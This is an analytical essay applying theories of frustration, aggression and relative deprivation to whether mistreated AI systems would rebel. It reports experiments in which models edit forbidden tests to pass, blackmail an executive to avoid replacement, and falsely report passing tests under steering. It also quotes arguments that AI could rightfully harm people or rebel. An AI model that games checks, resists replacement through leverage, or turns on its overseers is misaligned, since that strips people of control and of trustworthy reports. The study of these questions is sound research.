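# Social-science theories of grievance and rebellion applied to AI systems

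## The argument that mistreated AI would rebel

Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have proposed many theories of when mistreated people rebel against those above them and when they submit. Some focus on blocked goals, unfavorable comparison with others, or a learned sense that one's actions make no difference. Others give less weight to the sufferer's state of mind than to whether a revolt could succeed and who else would join it. The evidence for these theories comes from people and, in a few cases, from laboratory animals. In recent years a number of writers have applied the same ideas to artificial intelligence, mostly without naming a theory. They argue that if people mistreat AI systems, the systems will one day turn on people.

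A grievance is a judgment that one has been wronged or denied one's due, together with the resulting motive to act. Rebellion is open or covert action against those in authority that goes beyond complaint or openly stated refusal. Neither definition mentions feelings. An online essay, *Not understanding sentience is a significant x-risk*, describes a hypothetical "enslaved" AI that feels nothing, reasons from its own preferences that its treatment is morally wrong, and rebels. Whether an AI without feelings could have such a grievance is disputed.

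### Some terms for language models

Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text and can use it to operate other software. A model is defined by its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. A company can run many copies of one model at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever its tools have returned. Instances of the same model share everything it learned in training, but information from one instance's conversation reaches another only if messages pass between them.

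In pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents continue. *Persona selection model*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the result as "like an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model answers users in the way its developer prefers. The character it enacts in a given context, usually a helpful assistant, is its persona. Researchers can also steer a model while it runs, adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activations, such as one associated with desperation, to see how its behavior changes.

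### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People treat an AI system badly.
2. The system registers the treatment as bad or unfair.
3. It acquires a motive to act against those responsible.
4. It has the means to act, and the chance.
5. It acts.

Any step in the argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold. For example, a system might register an insult but not be inclined to act on it, or it might be inclined to act but unable to get out of its sandbox.

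The popular version of the argument compares mistreated AI to slaves. In *Sci-Fi AI*, LaBossiere notes that mistreated robots in fiction rebel for the same reasons people do, and thinks real machines on a par with people could too. He argues that companies would build such machines to own them, that the machines would probably know what moral status they deserved, and that it would make sense for them to revolt "if they could". He distinguishes this from the other stock plot, in which a military system decides its makers are a threat and strikes first, even if no one has mistreated it. He considers a robot rebellion far less likely than nuclear war or environmental collapse.

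Others have made the comparison with more alarm. The Conversation's *Careful how you treat today's AI* says that animals cannot take revenge on the people who hurt them, but sentient machines might. Watson, in *'It would be within its natural right to harm us'*, says that an AI could rightfully harm people to protect itself, and that showing it respect might make coexistence easier. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, sees similarities to imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of capable machines. The Irish Times' *‘I apologised to Claude’* (2026) asks whether conscious AI would make its maker "a kind of benevolent slave owner". By September 2026, partisan political news was also covering the question. Sibarium (2026), in *‘Suicidal Compassion’*, attacked Anthropic officials under a headline about the humans "enslaving" AI.

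Most of this writing is about how AI systems are treated and whether they can suffer. The motive for rebellion gets much less attention because the comparison with slavery implies one. Readers know that enslaved people resented their condition, and they assume that AI systems would resent theirs. That assumption is the step in the argument that most needs evidence.

Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, gives a reason for thinking that mistreated AI would rebel. Berg puts the chance that current leading models have some form of conscious experience at 25% to 35%. If they do, and training teaches them to deny it, they would have "rational grounds to conclude that humans can't be trusted", and they could also read about the human record of slavery and factory farming. This argument is more careful than the slavery comparison alone, though distrust is still some way short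 of rebellion.

Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, worries about the same step but starts from the opposite premise, that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues that a company that trains a model to think it may be conscious, and may be owed something, could produce a system that acts as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights. Suleyman doubts that anyone could control such a system, and directs the criticism at Anthropic over the document it uses to shape Claude's values.

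This suggests training models not to claim moral status, but three Anthropic researchers had already found a problem with that remedy. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think a model trained that way might infer that its assistant character does believe it deserves moral status and is lying under pressure. The model might then portray the character as resentful. So Suleyman and the Anthropic researchers agree that a belief in mistreatment could be dangerous whether or not it is true. They disagree about which training would instill that belief, a question that experiments could settle.

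### Schwitzgebel's claim

The most quoted philosophical statement on the subject, Schwitzgebel's draft paper *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025), argues that no system with humanlike moral standing should be both safe and aligned. This is a claim about how AI should be designed, though it is easy to misread as a forecast. The paper calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. The “persons” in the title are systems with moral standing similar to a human's, for example because they have rich capacities for joy, suffering and rational thought. Schwitzgebel reasons that such systems should be able to reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression, and that safe and aligned systems lack this capacity.

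The second premise rests on the idea that people who properly recognize their own worth will not put up with just anything, so a self-respecting person should be ready to rebel, violently if need be, when the oppression is bad enough. Schwitzgebel's test case is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only to serve the child who owns her. Klara is happy, but Schwitzgebel thinks building her would be an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to see herself as an equal and withheld the emotions she would need to do so. He grants that this will probably not persuade classical utilitarians, who weigh pleasure against suffering. He also allows exceptions, such as when only a safe and aligned AI person could save humanity.

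All of this concerns how designers should make persons, if they make any. It isn't a prediction about current systems, which Schwitzgebel does not say are persons. If anything, the example of Klara counts against the argument that mistreated AI would rebel. She is a person in a servile position who will never rebel because her makers designed her not to. Schwitzgebel objects to such designs, so he assumes they are possible. On this view, oppression doesn't produce revolt by itself. The person must also be inclined to rebel, and Schwitzgebel adds in passing that even an autonomous person can suppress that inclination "when the costs of rebellion are high".

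### Three routes from people to machines

A theory of why mistreated people rebel could hold for an AI because the AI has a similar psychology, because it imitates human patterns it learned from text, or because the theory is really about incentives that would apply to any agent with goals. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different evidence.

One version of the argument assumes that AI psychology is similar to ours, so that something in the model does the job that frustration or resentment does in a person. Leading experts disagree about whether AI consciousness is near (Schwitzgebel, *AI and Consciousness*), but an experiment can test whether such a state exists and affects behavior without settling that question. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tests. Separate measures of the state, such as the tone of the replies,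 the model's self-reports and readings of its activations, should rise and fall together. The state should predict behavior in settings unlike the one that brought it on. And if training is supposed to have changed the state, rather than just made the writing calmer, the trained model should behave differently from the original when both continue the same conversation.

One experiment tested whether rejection makes a model misbehave, using Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model received up to seven rejections of its answers, or the same number of neutral replies, and could then misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement, or quitting. Without any steering, it misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. The evidence that distress caused this difference was mixed. All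 the measures moved toward distress, but they peaked in different settings. Activation readings for frustration and desperation predicted misbehavior, but rejection did not make the model worse at an unrelated arithmetic task, and fairly weak steering toward desperation did not reproduce the effect. Extra training on calmly or neutrally narrated solutions reduced misbehavior in identical conversations, but the reduction was mostly general rather than specific to rejection.

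Almost all of the increase came from the model opening the answer key, and one of its explanations began "I have exhausted all logical approaches". That sounds more like running out of ideas than wanting revenge.

Steering experiments have found larger effects. Jhaveri and colleagues describe work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which steering models along a "pain" direction raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4% to 25–75%. Prompts that raised the same internal signal without steering never led to a harmful choice. These results show that a state of this kind can cause harm when researchers amplify it artificially, but not that bad treatment would amplify it enough to do so.

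The imitation route doesn't require such a state, only a model trained on a great deal of text about how people and fictional robots behave. Marks and colleagues give the clearest account. Pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the model represents the Assistant as a humanlike being forced to do menial work without its consent, it may simulate how such a being would react, including by sabotaging its developer in revenge. This could happen "whether or not the Assistant 'really is' conscious".

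The best evidence for imitation would be behavior that changes when the training text changes but the treatment doesn't, and some evidence of this kind exists. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and others in which adding more descriptions of malign AI to the pretraining text made the finished model behave worse, and adding benign ones made it behave better. Clichés also suggest imitation. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover that nothing in its post-training is likely to have rewarded. But human writing contains many examples of submission as well as revolt, so we can't predict from imitation alone which of the two a mistreated model would reproduce. That would depend on the persona and the context.

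It is also hard to tell imitation from psychology. Jhaveri and colleagues expect welfare-like states to arise partly because models learn from human writing, in which failure and emotion go together, and the relevant directions already exist in models that have had only pretraining. An experiment with no human story would help. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov come close, in work that Jhaveri and colleagues summarize. They trained a model by reward on a maze with no emotional content and found that this engaged an internal axis for how well things were going. This favors psychology, since a maze gives the model no script to follow, but the axis existed before the maze training and was presumably learned from text.

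The remaining route to rebellion is through incentives, and it requires the fewest assumptions about the machine. An agent with almost any goal may have reason to resist people who stand in its way, even if they treat it politely. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) and an online essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, defend AI rights on roughly this basis, as a way to lower the risk of conflict rather than to relieve suffering. This route would be more plausible if AI systems' behavior depended on the stakes and the odds of success but not on the tone of their treatment, or if systems that had never seen human text resisted. Goal-directed play, at least, does not depend on such text, since networks have learned superhuman chess and Go with no human games to copy. Suleyman's account of a 2026 incident, which includes no grievance, describes agents that were told to maximize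 a benchmark score and coordinated a hacking attack to do so.

Jhaveri and colleagues doubt that goals can explain all bad behavior by AI models. Safety researchers usually attribute such behavior to a model either gaming a flawed measure of success or pursuing goals that conflict with ours. Neither explanation requires grievance, and either could account for a reported AI "rebellion". But in one experiment, steering a model toward desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while on their reading its goals and its understanding of the situation stayed the same.

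### From complaint to revolt

The word "rebel" is too broad here, because responses to bad treatment can range from grumbling to insurrection, and evidence that mistreatment causes one is poor evidence that it causes the other.

| Outcome | In a language model | Rebellion? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Objects or expresses distress, and does the task | No |
| Reduced effort | Knowingly does worse work than it can | Only if hidden and aimed at those in charge |
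| Open refusal | Declines the task and says so | No |
| Sabotage | Secretly damages the work, or the means of overseeing it | Yes |
| Coordinated revolt | Many instances act together against those in control | Yes |

The order is roughly from least to most harmful, but openness matters as much. An operator who gets a refusal knows the AI won't do the task, but may not notice quietly bad work for months.

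Some AI systems are designed to refuse. Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, proposed "AI Rebel Agents" whose protests and objections would serve ethics and safety. In this literature, a rebel agent is one that may reject a goal or plan that conflicts with its own motivation. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, prefer the narrower term "non-compliance". Their examples include a robot guide dog that won't step into the road because a driver is running the red light, and an assistant that declines to send phishing emails. They require the machine to justify its refusal, and they want people to make the final decision in at least some cases.

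Their rules on when a user may overrule the machine are a little surprising. The user may not force it to obey if that would endanger bystanders, and may insist only in an emergency if obeying would damage the machine itself. But the user may override a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds after arguing the point with the machine and accepting liability, so the rules could still allow the phishing emails to be sent.

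An AI's response to being overridden is a good test of whether it has rebelled. An assistant that objects to sending emails but sends them when overruled has stayed within its design. If it secretly breaks the links in them, it has rebelled, even if its motives are good and nobody has mistreated it. Experimenters don't always classify behavior this way. Jhaveri and colleagues count both quitting a task and reading a forbidden answer key as misbehavior, although a model that openly quits has not rebelled against anyone.

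## Frustration and aggression

One of the oldest theories of why people turn on others comes from *Frustration and aggression* (1939), in which Dollard, Sears and colleagues proposed that aggression always presupposes frustration and that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. By frustration they meant an event that stops a person from reaching a goal he or she expected to reach, not a feeling. A child is frustrated when someone pulls his or her hand out of the sweet jar, whereas a child who has never had sweets is only deprived.

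A blocked goal produces an instigation to aggression, a push to attack that the person may not act on. Fear of punishment can hold the person back, and it inhibits open attacks more than quiet ones because people mostly punish what they can see. If the person can't identify who is to blame, or can't safely attack them, the aggression may shift to someone weaker, which psychologists call displacement. The attack then brings relief, or catharsis, according to a summary of the theory by EBSCO, a library reference company.

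Inhibition and displacement matter most for rebellion. The theory predicts more bullying than revolution, because the people in charge are usually the ones who can punish. A frustrated subordinate would often leave them alone and attack someone weaker, or hurt them in a way they won't notice.

### Miller's revision, and Berkowitz's

In *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, Miller, Sears and colleagues (1941) withdrew the claim, made two years earlier, that frustration always leads to aggression. They wrote instead that frustration produces instigations to several types of response, including aggression. They kept the claim that aggression presupposes frustration, at least as a working hypothesis.

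These responses are ranked by strength. Someone whose front door won't open might jiggle the key, try the back door, phone a neighbor or kick the door, and they first do whichever they are most inclined to do. If they try the back door and it opens, the urge to kick fades too. If it doesn't open, they become less inclined to try it again and move on to the next response. Aggression therefore becomes likelier as peaceful responses fail. Miller and colleagues did not say that aggression must eventually occur, because whether it does depended on quantities nobody knew how to measure.

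This version is much easier to defend than the original, perhaps too easy, because whenever a frustrated person does nothing aggressive, a defender can say that the instigation was there but something stronger held it back. Miller and colleagues saw the problem and suggested two ways to detect a hidden instigation. An experimenter could remove the fear of punishment and see whether an attack follows, or could add a second frustration, too small to provoke aggression by itself, and see whether the two together do. Both tests would be easier to run on a language model than on a person, since a researcher can replay the same conversation repeatedly and change one thing.

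The 1941 version doesn't require suffering or assume that the link between frustration and aggression is innate. In principle, it could cover any agent that has goals and a ranked set of responses, but it doesn't specify whether aggression is one of those responses. A losing chess program, for example, has no aggressive response available.

Berkowitz (1989) argued in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* that frustrations create aggressive inclinations to the degree that they arouse negative affect, meaning an unpleasant emotional state. The frustration need not be arbitrary or aimed at the person who suffers it, but the person's interpretation can make it more or less unpleasant. Berkowitz also limited the original claim to hostile, emotional aggression, which excludes harm that someone does calmly as a means to an end. If Berkowitz is right, a blocked goal should make an AI system aggressive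 only if something in the system has the same effect as unpleasant feelings have in people.

### Cotton prices and lynching

For decades the best-known evidence that frustration drives violence in whole societies came from the American South. In 1940 Hovland and Sears argued that economic downturns frustrate people, who then attack vulnerable groups whether or not those groups caused the trouble. They reported a strong relationship between lynchings of Black Americans from 1882 to 1930 and two measures of the economy, cotton prices and an index of national business conditions. Social scientists went on citing the result, which one group of skeptics called "a thesis too good to be false", even after Mintz objected to the statistics in 1946.

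In 1998 Green, Glaser and Rich re-examined the data in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*. They began with a more modern reanalysis, which had found no clear link between lynchings and cotton prices but a correlation of −0.42 between lynchings and the business index. (A correlation of −1 would mean that lynchings rose in perfect step as the economy fell, and 0 would mean no relationship.) The reanalysis had used the logarithm of the number of lynchings, and the correlation shrank to −0.20 with the number itself. Dropping the last ten years of data had a similar effect, as did replacing the index, which economic historians have otherwise ignored, with growth in national product.

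Green and colleagues then extended the series into the Great Depression, when the theory should have fit best. Between 1930 and 1931, national product per person fell by 8.5%, and lynchings fell from 20 to 12. The next year, product per person fell by another 15.4%, and lynchings fell to 6. They also found no robust link between unemployment and hate crimes in modern monthly data from New York City. They suspect that aggression caused by frustration fades too quickly to show up in such figures, and that it depends on prominent politicians blaming someone.

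Economic conditions may still have mattered locally. National prices are a crude measure of a district's economy, because a poor crop elsewhere raises the price the district gets for a good one. *Saving lives one bale at a time* (Lombardi and Mriziq, 2022) therefore used local harvests from the early twentieth century. Heavy rain in May reduced the cotton yield, and a poor yield made a lynching more likely in the year after the harvest. May rain is unlikely to lead to a lynching the following winter except by ruining the crop, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the old correlations.

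The rainfall results aren't necessarily evidence for frustration, though. Christian (2014), in *Lynchings, Labour, and Cotton in the US South*, argues that when low cotton prices reduced the demand for labor, white workers used lynching to scare off Black competitors. On that account, the killers had an economic purpose, and whether they were frustrated hardly matters. A ruined crop both frustrates people and makes work scarce, so the rainfall results can't separate the two explanations.

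Even a solid result here would have revealed little about revolt, because the mobs belonged to the dominant group and their victims did not. The case tests displacement of aggression onto weaker people and provides no evidence about when those people fight back.

### Failing tasks and cheating models

With language models, researchers can look for the hidden instigation directly, which Miller could not do. If the 1941 theory carries over, a model whose honest attempts keep failing should build up some internal state that makes it abandon those attempts for something worse.

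Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such a state in three models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. The bad behavior they studied was reward hacking, or passing a test by a shortcut instead of doing the task. They had each model write short stories about fifty tasks, such as merging old code, tuning a neglected piano or reviving a sourdough starter. In some stories the work advanced, and in others every fix broke something else. They told the models not to say how the task was going or mention anyone's feelings, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each kind of story, subtracted one average from the other, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral dialogues. They call the resulting direction "task badness".

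To check this, they showed the models a sentence reporting that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds.

The models then received coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade changing the tests. A well-behaved model would report that the task was impossible, but the models often edited the tests instead.

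In Qwen, task badness rose over the ten turns before the first forbidden edit, from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It barely changed in runs where the model never cheated. In runs where the model did cheat, it peaked just after the edit, then fell sharply to 0.8% by the end, close to the level on a solvable version of the task. It ended at 5.6% in runs where the model kept failing without cheating.

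No particular level set off the cheating. Of the runs that never cheated, 73% at some point reached the level at which other runs did. A rise within the run was more informative. Given one cheating run and one honest run, choosing the one with the larger rise would correctly identify the cheating run 77% of the time. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compare this to students in an exam that is going badly, who are more likely to cheat but don't all start at the same point.

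These results could be correlational, so the researchers also steered the models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, at the largest steering strengths that left it working more or less normally.

| Model and task | Task badness subtracted | No steering | Task badness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first impossible task | 39% | 97% | – |
| Qwen, second impossible task | – | 41% | 87% |
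| Gemma, impossible task | 20% | 42% | 56% |
| Gemma, office task with a rival's work in reach | 32% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, hard but solvable puzzle | 4% | 19% | 17% |

The Qwen results are the clearest. Steering changed how long the model kept trying, but at these doses it still identified the tests as impossible. With task badness subtracted, the runs that still cheated did so at around turn 62 instead of turn 45, and most of the others kept submitting honest fixes until they ran out of attempts. With task badness added, Qwen stopped submitting honest fixes sooner and wrote things like "I've been going in circles".

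Subtracting desperation, by comparison, reduced cheating on the first task only to 64%, and subtracting a direction for impossible tasks reduced it to 80%. Subtracting a random direction had no effect. The researchers also split task badness into a part that overlaps with emotion directions and a part that doesn't. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, compared with 70% for the other part. The emotional part was closest to desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. This partly supports Berkowitz's idea that the unpleasantness matters more than the obstacle, if these directions have anything to do with unpleasantness.

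Larger doses eliminated the cheating because Qwen no longer recognized that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs at the highest dose, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed when the output showed a failure. Such an agent would look well behaved on a cheating test but be useless or dangerous in any job that depends on noticing mistakes.

Results from the other two models were less clear. In GPT-OSS, task badness was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so it didn't distinguish between them. Subtracting it reduced cheating, but subtracting one of two random directions reduced cheating even more, apparently by making the model reason for longer and solve more puzzles honestly. The GPT-OSS steering result therefore isn't evidence for task badness in particular. Gemma behaved somewhat like Qwen on the impossible task, but the differences in the table for the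 office task are within the range of chance. In that task, the model could cheat by opening a competitor's finished work, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that task badness drives only the cheating that a model recognizes as cheating, which is plausible but rests on one task.

Another problem is that the steering that worked in Qwen was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. Weak steering also fell short in the rejection experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues, which suggests the same conclusion.

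### Blackmail

Blackmail, unlike cheating on a test, has a particular victim. A small case study posted online tried to raise and lower the rate of blackmail in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model plays an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 67% of runs, all with the same prompt. The experimenter then built a steering direction from twenty pairs of sentences, each describing the same situation in a desperate and a calm tone. Steering toward calm reduced blackmail to 13%, and steering toward desperation raised it to 80%.

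Each figure comes from only 15 to 20 runs, so the increase to 80% amounts to two or three extra cases and could easily be luck. The drop to 13% is harder to put down to luck, but it lacks a control, because the experimenter never steered the model by the same amount in a random direction. A control does exist at double the strength. There, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, while each of four random directions turned everything into nonsense. (Double-strength desperation also brought blackmail to zero, but by then the model was writing mostly gibberish.)

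It is also unclear whether emotion was the cause. The desperation direction overlapped heavily with another that predicted whether the model was about to blackmail, but steering along that second direction had almost no effect. The experimenter applied the two directions at different layers of the network and on different scales, which might explain why their effects differed. The experimenter put the odds that the emotional interpretation is right at about even.

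Even if it is right, the purpose of the blackmail is still to avoid replacement, and an agent with no feelings could have the same purpose. To show hostile aggression in Berkowitz's sense, the model would have to harm the executive when doing so gained it nothing.

### How models answer abuse

Some people insult AI systems as well as giving them impossible tasks. The theory predicts that an insulted system will respond aggressively to the user, because the person to blame is present in the conversation.

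In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on harmless requests, such as fixing code or planning something, in English and Chinese. Over five turns, the user went from polite to frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, and remained so. Each model had 48 of these conversations. The researchers checked whether the last reply did any work on the task, whether it offered further help, and whether it permanently ended the conversation.

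Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently ended half of its conversations, typically with a curt line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 31%, Qwen3 Max in 27% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 21%. The other four models never did. Claude Fable 5 nearly always objected to the user's tone. It offered further help every time but did visible work on the task in only 7 of its 48 final replies. Grok 4.5 just kept working in 44 of 48.

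The timing looks a little like frustration building up. Models left no conversations in the first three turns, four at the fourth turn, and 62 at the fifth. But the insults were also worst at the fifth turn, so the design can't separate an accumulating state from a reaction to the latest message. In a smaller comparison, models almost never left when users stayed frustrated but didn't insult them.

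Differences this large between models suggest that their training matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 never ended a conversation, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, ended nearly a third of its conversations, a difference that a law of psychology can't explain.

Leaving is open refusal, and so it isn't rebellion. The study could not have found much else, because its coding scheme had no category for a hostile reply and didn't measure whether the work was any good. A model that took its revenge by slipping a bug into the code would have counted as doing the task. (Guey and colleagues make no claims about what went on inside the models.)

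*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analyzes 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where people compare models. After correcting for false alarms, it estimates that about 0.9% of user messages mistreated the assistant, a category that includes attempts to bully it into breaking its rules. Visitors to such a site like to provoke models, so the figure may not hold for ordinary use.

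Their data do contain a pattern that seems to fit Miller's frustration-aggression theory, but it is in the users' behavior. Insults and threats increased as a session went on, whereas attempts to override a model's rules clustered in the first message, before anything had gone wrong. Users were also more likely to turn hostile right after the assistant apologized, perhaps because an apology often means that it has just failed at something. Across models, however, the more apologetic ones received less hostility overall.

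### Whether cheating counts as aggression

Qwen's behavior fits the first half of Miller's theory rather well. Its honest attempts failed one after another, and eventually a lower-ranked response took over. But aggression is supposed to be directed at someone, and editing a test file isn't. The edit is close to sabotage because it damages a check that people rely on, but its aim was to make the test pass, and there is no sign that it was meant to hurt or escape the people behind the test.

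The fall in task badness after Qwen's edit fits Miller's account better than it fits catharsis. In the 1939 theory, catharsis happens when an attack relieves tension even though the goal is still out of reach, but Qwen's edit got it past the obstacle, or at least seemed to. Miller predicts that once some other response has dealt with the blocked goal, the instigation to aggression weakens and aggression may never occur. On this reading, a model that gets past an obstacle by cheating has less reason to become aggressive.

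Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that if training rewards a cheat that also ends the bad state, it will reinforce the whole sequence from failure to the bad state to cheating. They also expect cheating late in long runs of repeated failure, and much of the work that companies want to give AI agents involves such runs.

A test of the theory would need to separate aggression from harm that helps a model complete its task. Researchers could have a reviewer repeatedly reject a model's work, then give the model a chance to hurt the reviewer in a way that doesn't help with the task, such as by adding a spiteful entry to a personnel file. They could include a second reviewer who had rejected nothing to see whether the model directs harm at the person responsible. If repeated failure led models to cheat more but not to choose the spiteful option, we could drop the word "aggression" and say that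 models take shortcuts when their goals are blocked.

### What the directions represent

For Berkowitz's version, it matters a great deal whether a direction like task badness resembles an unpleasant state. The direction might instead be the model's estimate of how the work is going, or it might reflect little more than which words tend to occur together.

Barenholtz (2026) argues in *World Properties without World Models* for taking word associations seriously. The study used static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears near. A sentence is represented by the average of its words' lists, ignoring word order. Nothing in this procedure could be in pain, yet the averages ranked a sentence about pain above a carefully matched control 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the activations of language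 models. They also picked the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of stories, where guessing would get about 8%, even though the stories' writer was told never to name the emotion.

That result is a problem for *Breaking Bad*, which also relied on stories without emotional words. Stories that avoid the word "frustrated" can still contain words for things going wrong, such as rollbacks, timeouts and third attempts. So finding a direction that separates good stories from bad ones shows very little. But it's hard to see how word associations alone would make task badness rise with the number of failures and not with the number of seconds in the same sentence. Barenholtz also says explicitly that the method cannot address the results of steering. I think word associations are a good explanation for why such directions are so easy to find, but they don't explain well why the directions affect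 behavior.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, focuses more on the difference between estimating how things are going and feeling good or bad about it. Williams examined several studies that claim to have found functional counterparts of pleasure and displeasure, meaning states that play the same role whether or not anyone feels them. These studies included the maze experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov. Williams accepts that they found real internal states that respond systematically to circumstances and affect behavior. But a preference would do that too, as would a belief about how things are going or a model's record of what the character it is playing would feel. A chess player, for example, can know she is losing without minding much.

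Williams argues that a state should meet several more specific conditions to count as the functional equivalent of feeling bad. It should push the system to get away from whatever caused it, and also to change the state itself, as a headache makes people take a painkiller even when that does nothing about the cause. It should be the system's own state, unlike a belief about someone else's feelings, and it should probably bias attention and memory as moods do. The studies had tested hardly any of these conditions.

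Ren and colleagues let models end conversations, and the models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation that they separately reported made them less happy. Williams points out that a model trained to regard certain topics as inappropriate might both end such conversations and call them sad, without an unpleasant state causing either behavior. The same objection applies to the models that ended conversations with abusive users.

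By these standards, task badness looks more like the chess player's estimate than like a headache. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe it as a general interpretation of how progress is going. They extracted it from stories about other people's leaking pipes and broken builds, so it evidently isn't specific to the model's own troubles. The large effect of its emotional part suggests the opposite, but the same doubts apply to the emotion directions that define that part.

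The answer matters in practice even to people who don't care whether models feel anything. If the state belongs to a character the model is playing, then a different character should react differently to the same failures, and developers could change the character. If it is an estimate of progress, suppressing it risks the blindness that Qwen showed at high doses, and it would be safer to give the model an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. If it works like displeasure, a failing model should be willing to give something up to get rid of it. None of the studies Williams examined offered a model a way to lower the state without making the task easier.

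## Relative deprivation and unfair treatment

Relative deprivation is the judgment that one is worse off than some chosen standard and deserves better, which leads to resentment. The standard may be a colleague, another group, one's own past, or a promise. For example, people can feel cheated when they learn that a colleague got more for the same work, even if nobody has blocked their goals. Someone who never makes the comparison should feel no relative deprivation, however little they have. This is the main difference from the frustration-aggression hypothesis.

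The idea of relative deprivation came out of surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found that men in the Army Air Corps were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen were, although the Air Corps promoted its men much faster. Stouffer argued in 1949 that the men compared themselves with others in their own branch. An airman who hadn't been promoted knew many similar men who had, while a military policeman's peers were rising as slowly as he was.

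Stouffer offered relative deprivation as a guess after the fact and never measured it directly. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (2012), blame that omission for the hundreds of different and sometimes conflicting measures researchers have used since.

### Conditions for resentment

In 1966 the sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished personal deprivation from group deprivation. A woman who earns less than the man at the next desk may resent the gap for her own sake or as another case of women earning less. Smith and colleagues expect personal deprivation to lead to things people do for themselves, such as taking a second job or stealing, and group deprivation to lead to protest and prejudice against outsiders. Researchers have often confused the two by asking people about their own circumstances and then trying to predict who would join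 a protest.

*The Deprivation-Protest Paradox* (Power 2018) draws on Runciman and later psychologists to list the conditions for resentment. People resent lacking something only if others who are similar or salient to them have it, and if they want it, feel entitled to it, think they could get it, and don't blame themselves for lacking it. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, a clerk may know what the director earns but not resent earning less, because the clerk thinks the director deserves it.

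The psychologist Robert Folger added in 1987 that people must be able to imagine a fairer procedure that would have treated them better, and must see little prospect of improvement soon. The second condition seems to conflict with the requirement that what they want be attainable. Both can hold if people think they could have it but that it won't arrive on its own.

Self-blame can discourage protest across a whole country. Irish national output fell by almost 10% in 2009 and unemployment peaked at 14.7% in 2012, yet people accepted harsh austerity with little protest while demonstrators fought the police in Athens and Madrid. When Power interviewed unemployed young people and members of the elite, both groups told him that you reap what you sow, and many of the young people held their own spending partly responsible for the crash. Large demonstrations came in 2014 and 2015, when Ireland had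 the fastest-growing economy in Europe. By then people expected to share in the recovery, and they blamed the government because most of them had not. But the government had also just introduced a charge for water, and a new charge can provoke protest without any sense of relative deprivation.

### Getting more and feeling worse off

In his 1856 account of the French Revolution, Alexis de Tocqueville similarly observed that discontent had been highest in the parts of France that had improved most. In 1962 James C. Davies proposed, more specifically, that revolutions are most likely when a brief decline follows a long period of improvement, because people still expect more after the improvement has stopped. The theory is usually called the J-curve, because a graph of what people get rises for a long time and then bends down, like an upside-down J.

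The political scientist Ted Gurr gave a more general version in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). Gurr compared the goods that people think are rightfully theirs, E, with the goods they think they can get and keep, C. As a proportion, the gap is

(E − C) / E

Suppose people expect 10 units of something and can get 8, so their deprivation is 20% of what they expected. A few years later they can get 12 but have come to expect 20. They can get 50% more than before, but their deprivation has doubled to 40%. If the supply then drops to 9 while they still expect 20, as in Davies's pattern, their deprivation rises to 55%, even though 9 is more than they started with.

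Gurr measures the gap as a proportion of what people expected. People who expect 40 and get 30 are 10 short, which is more than the 8 in the second case, but they count as less deprived because 10 is only 25% of what they expected.

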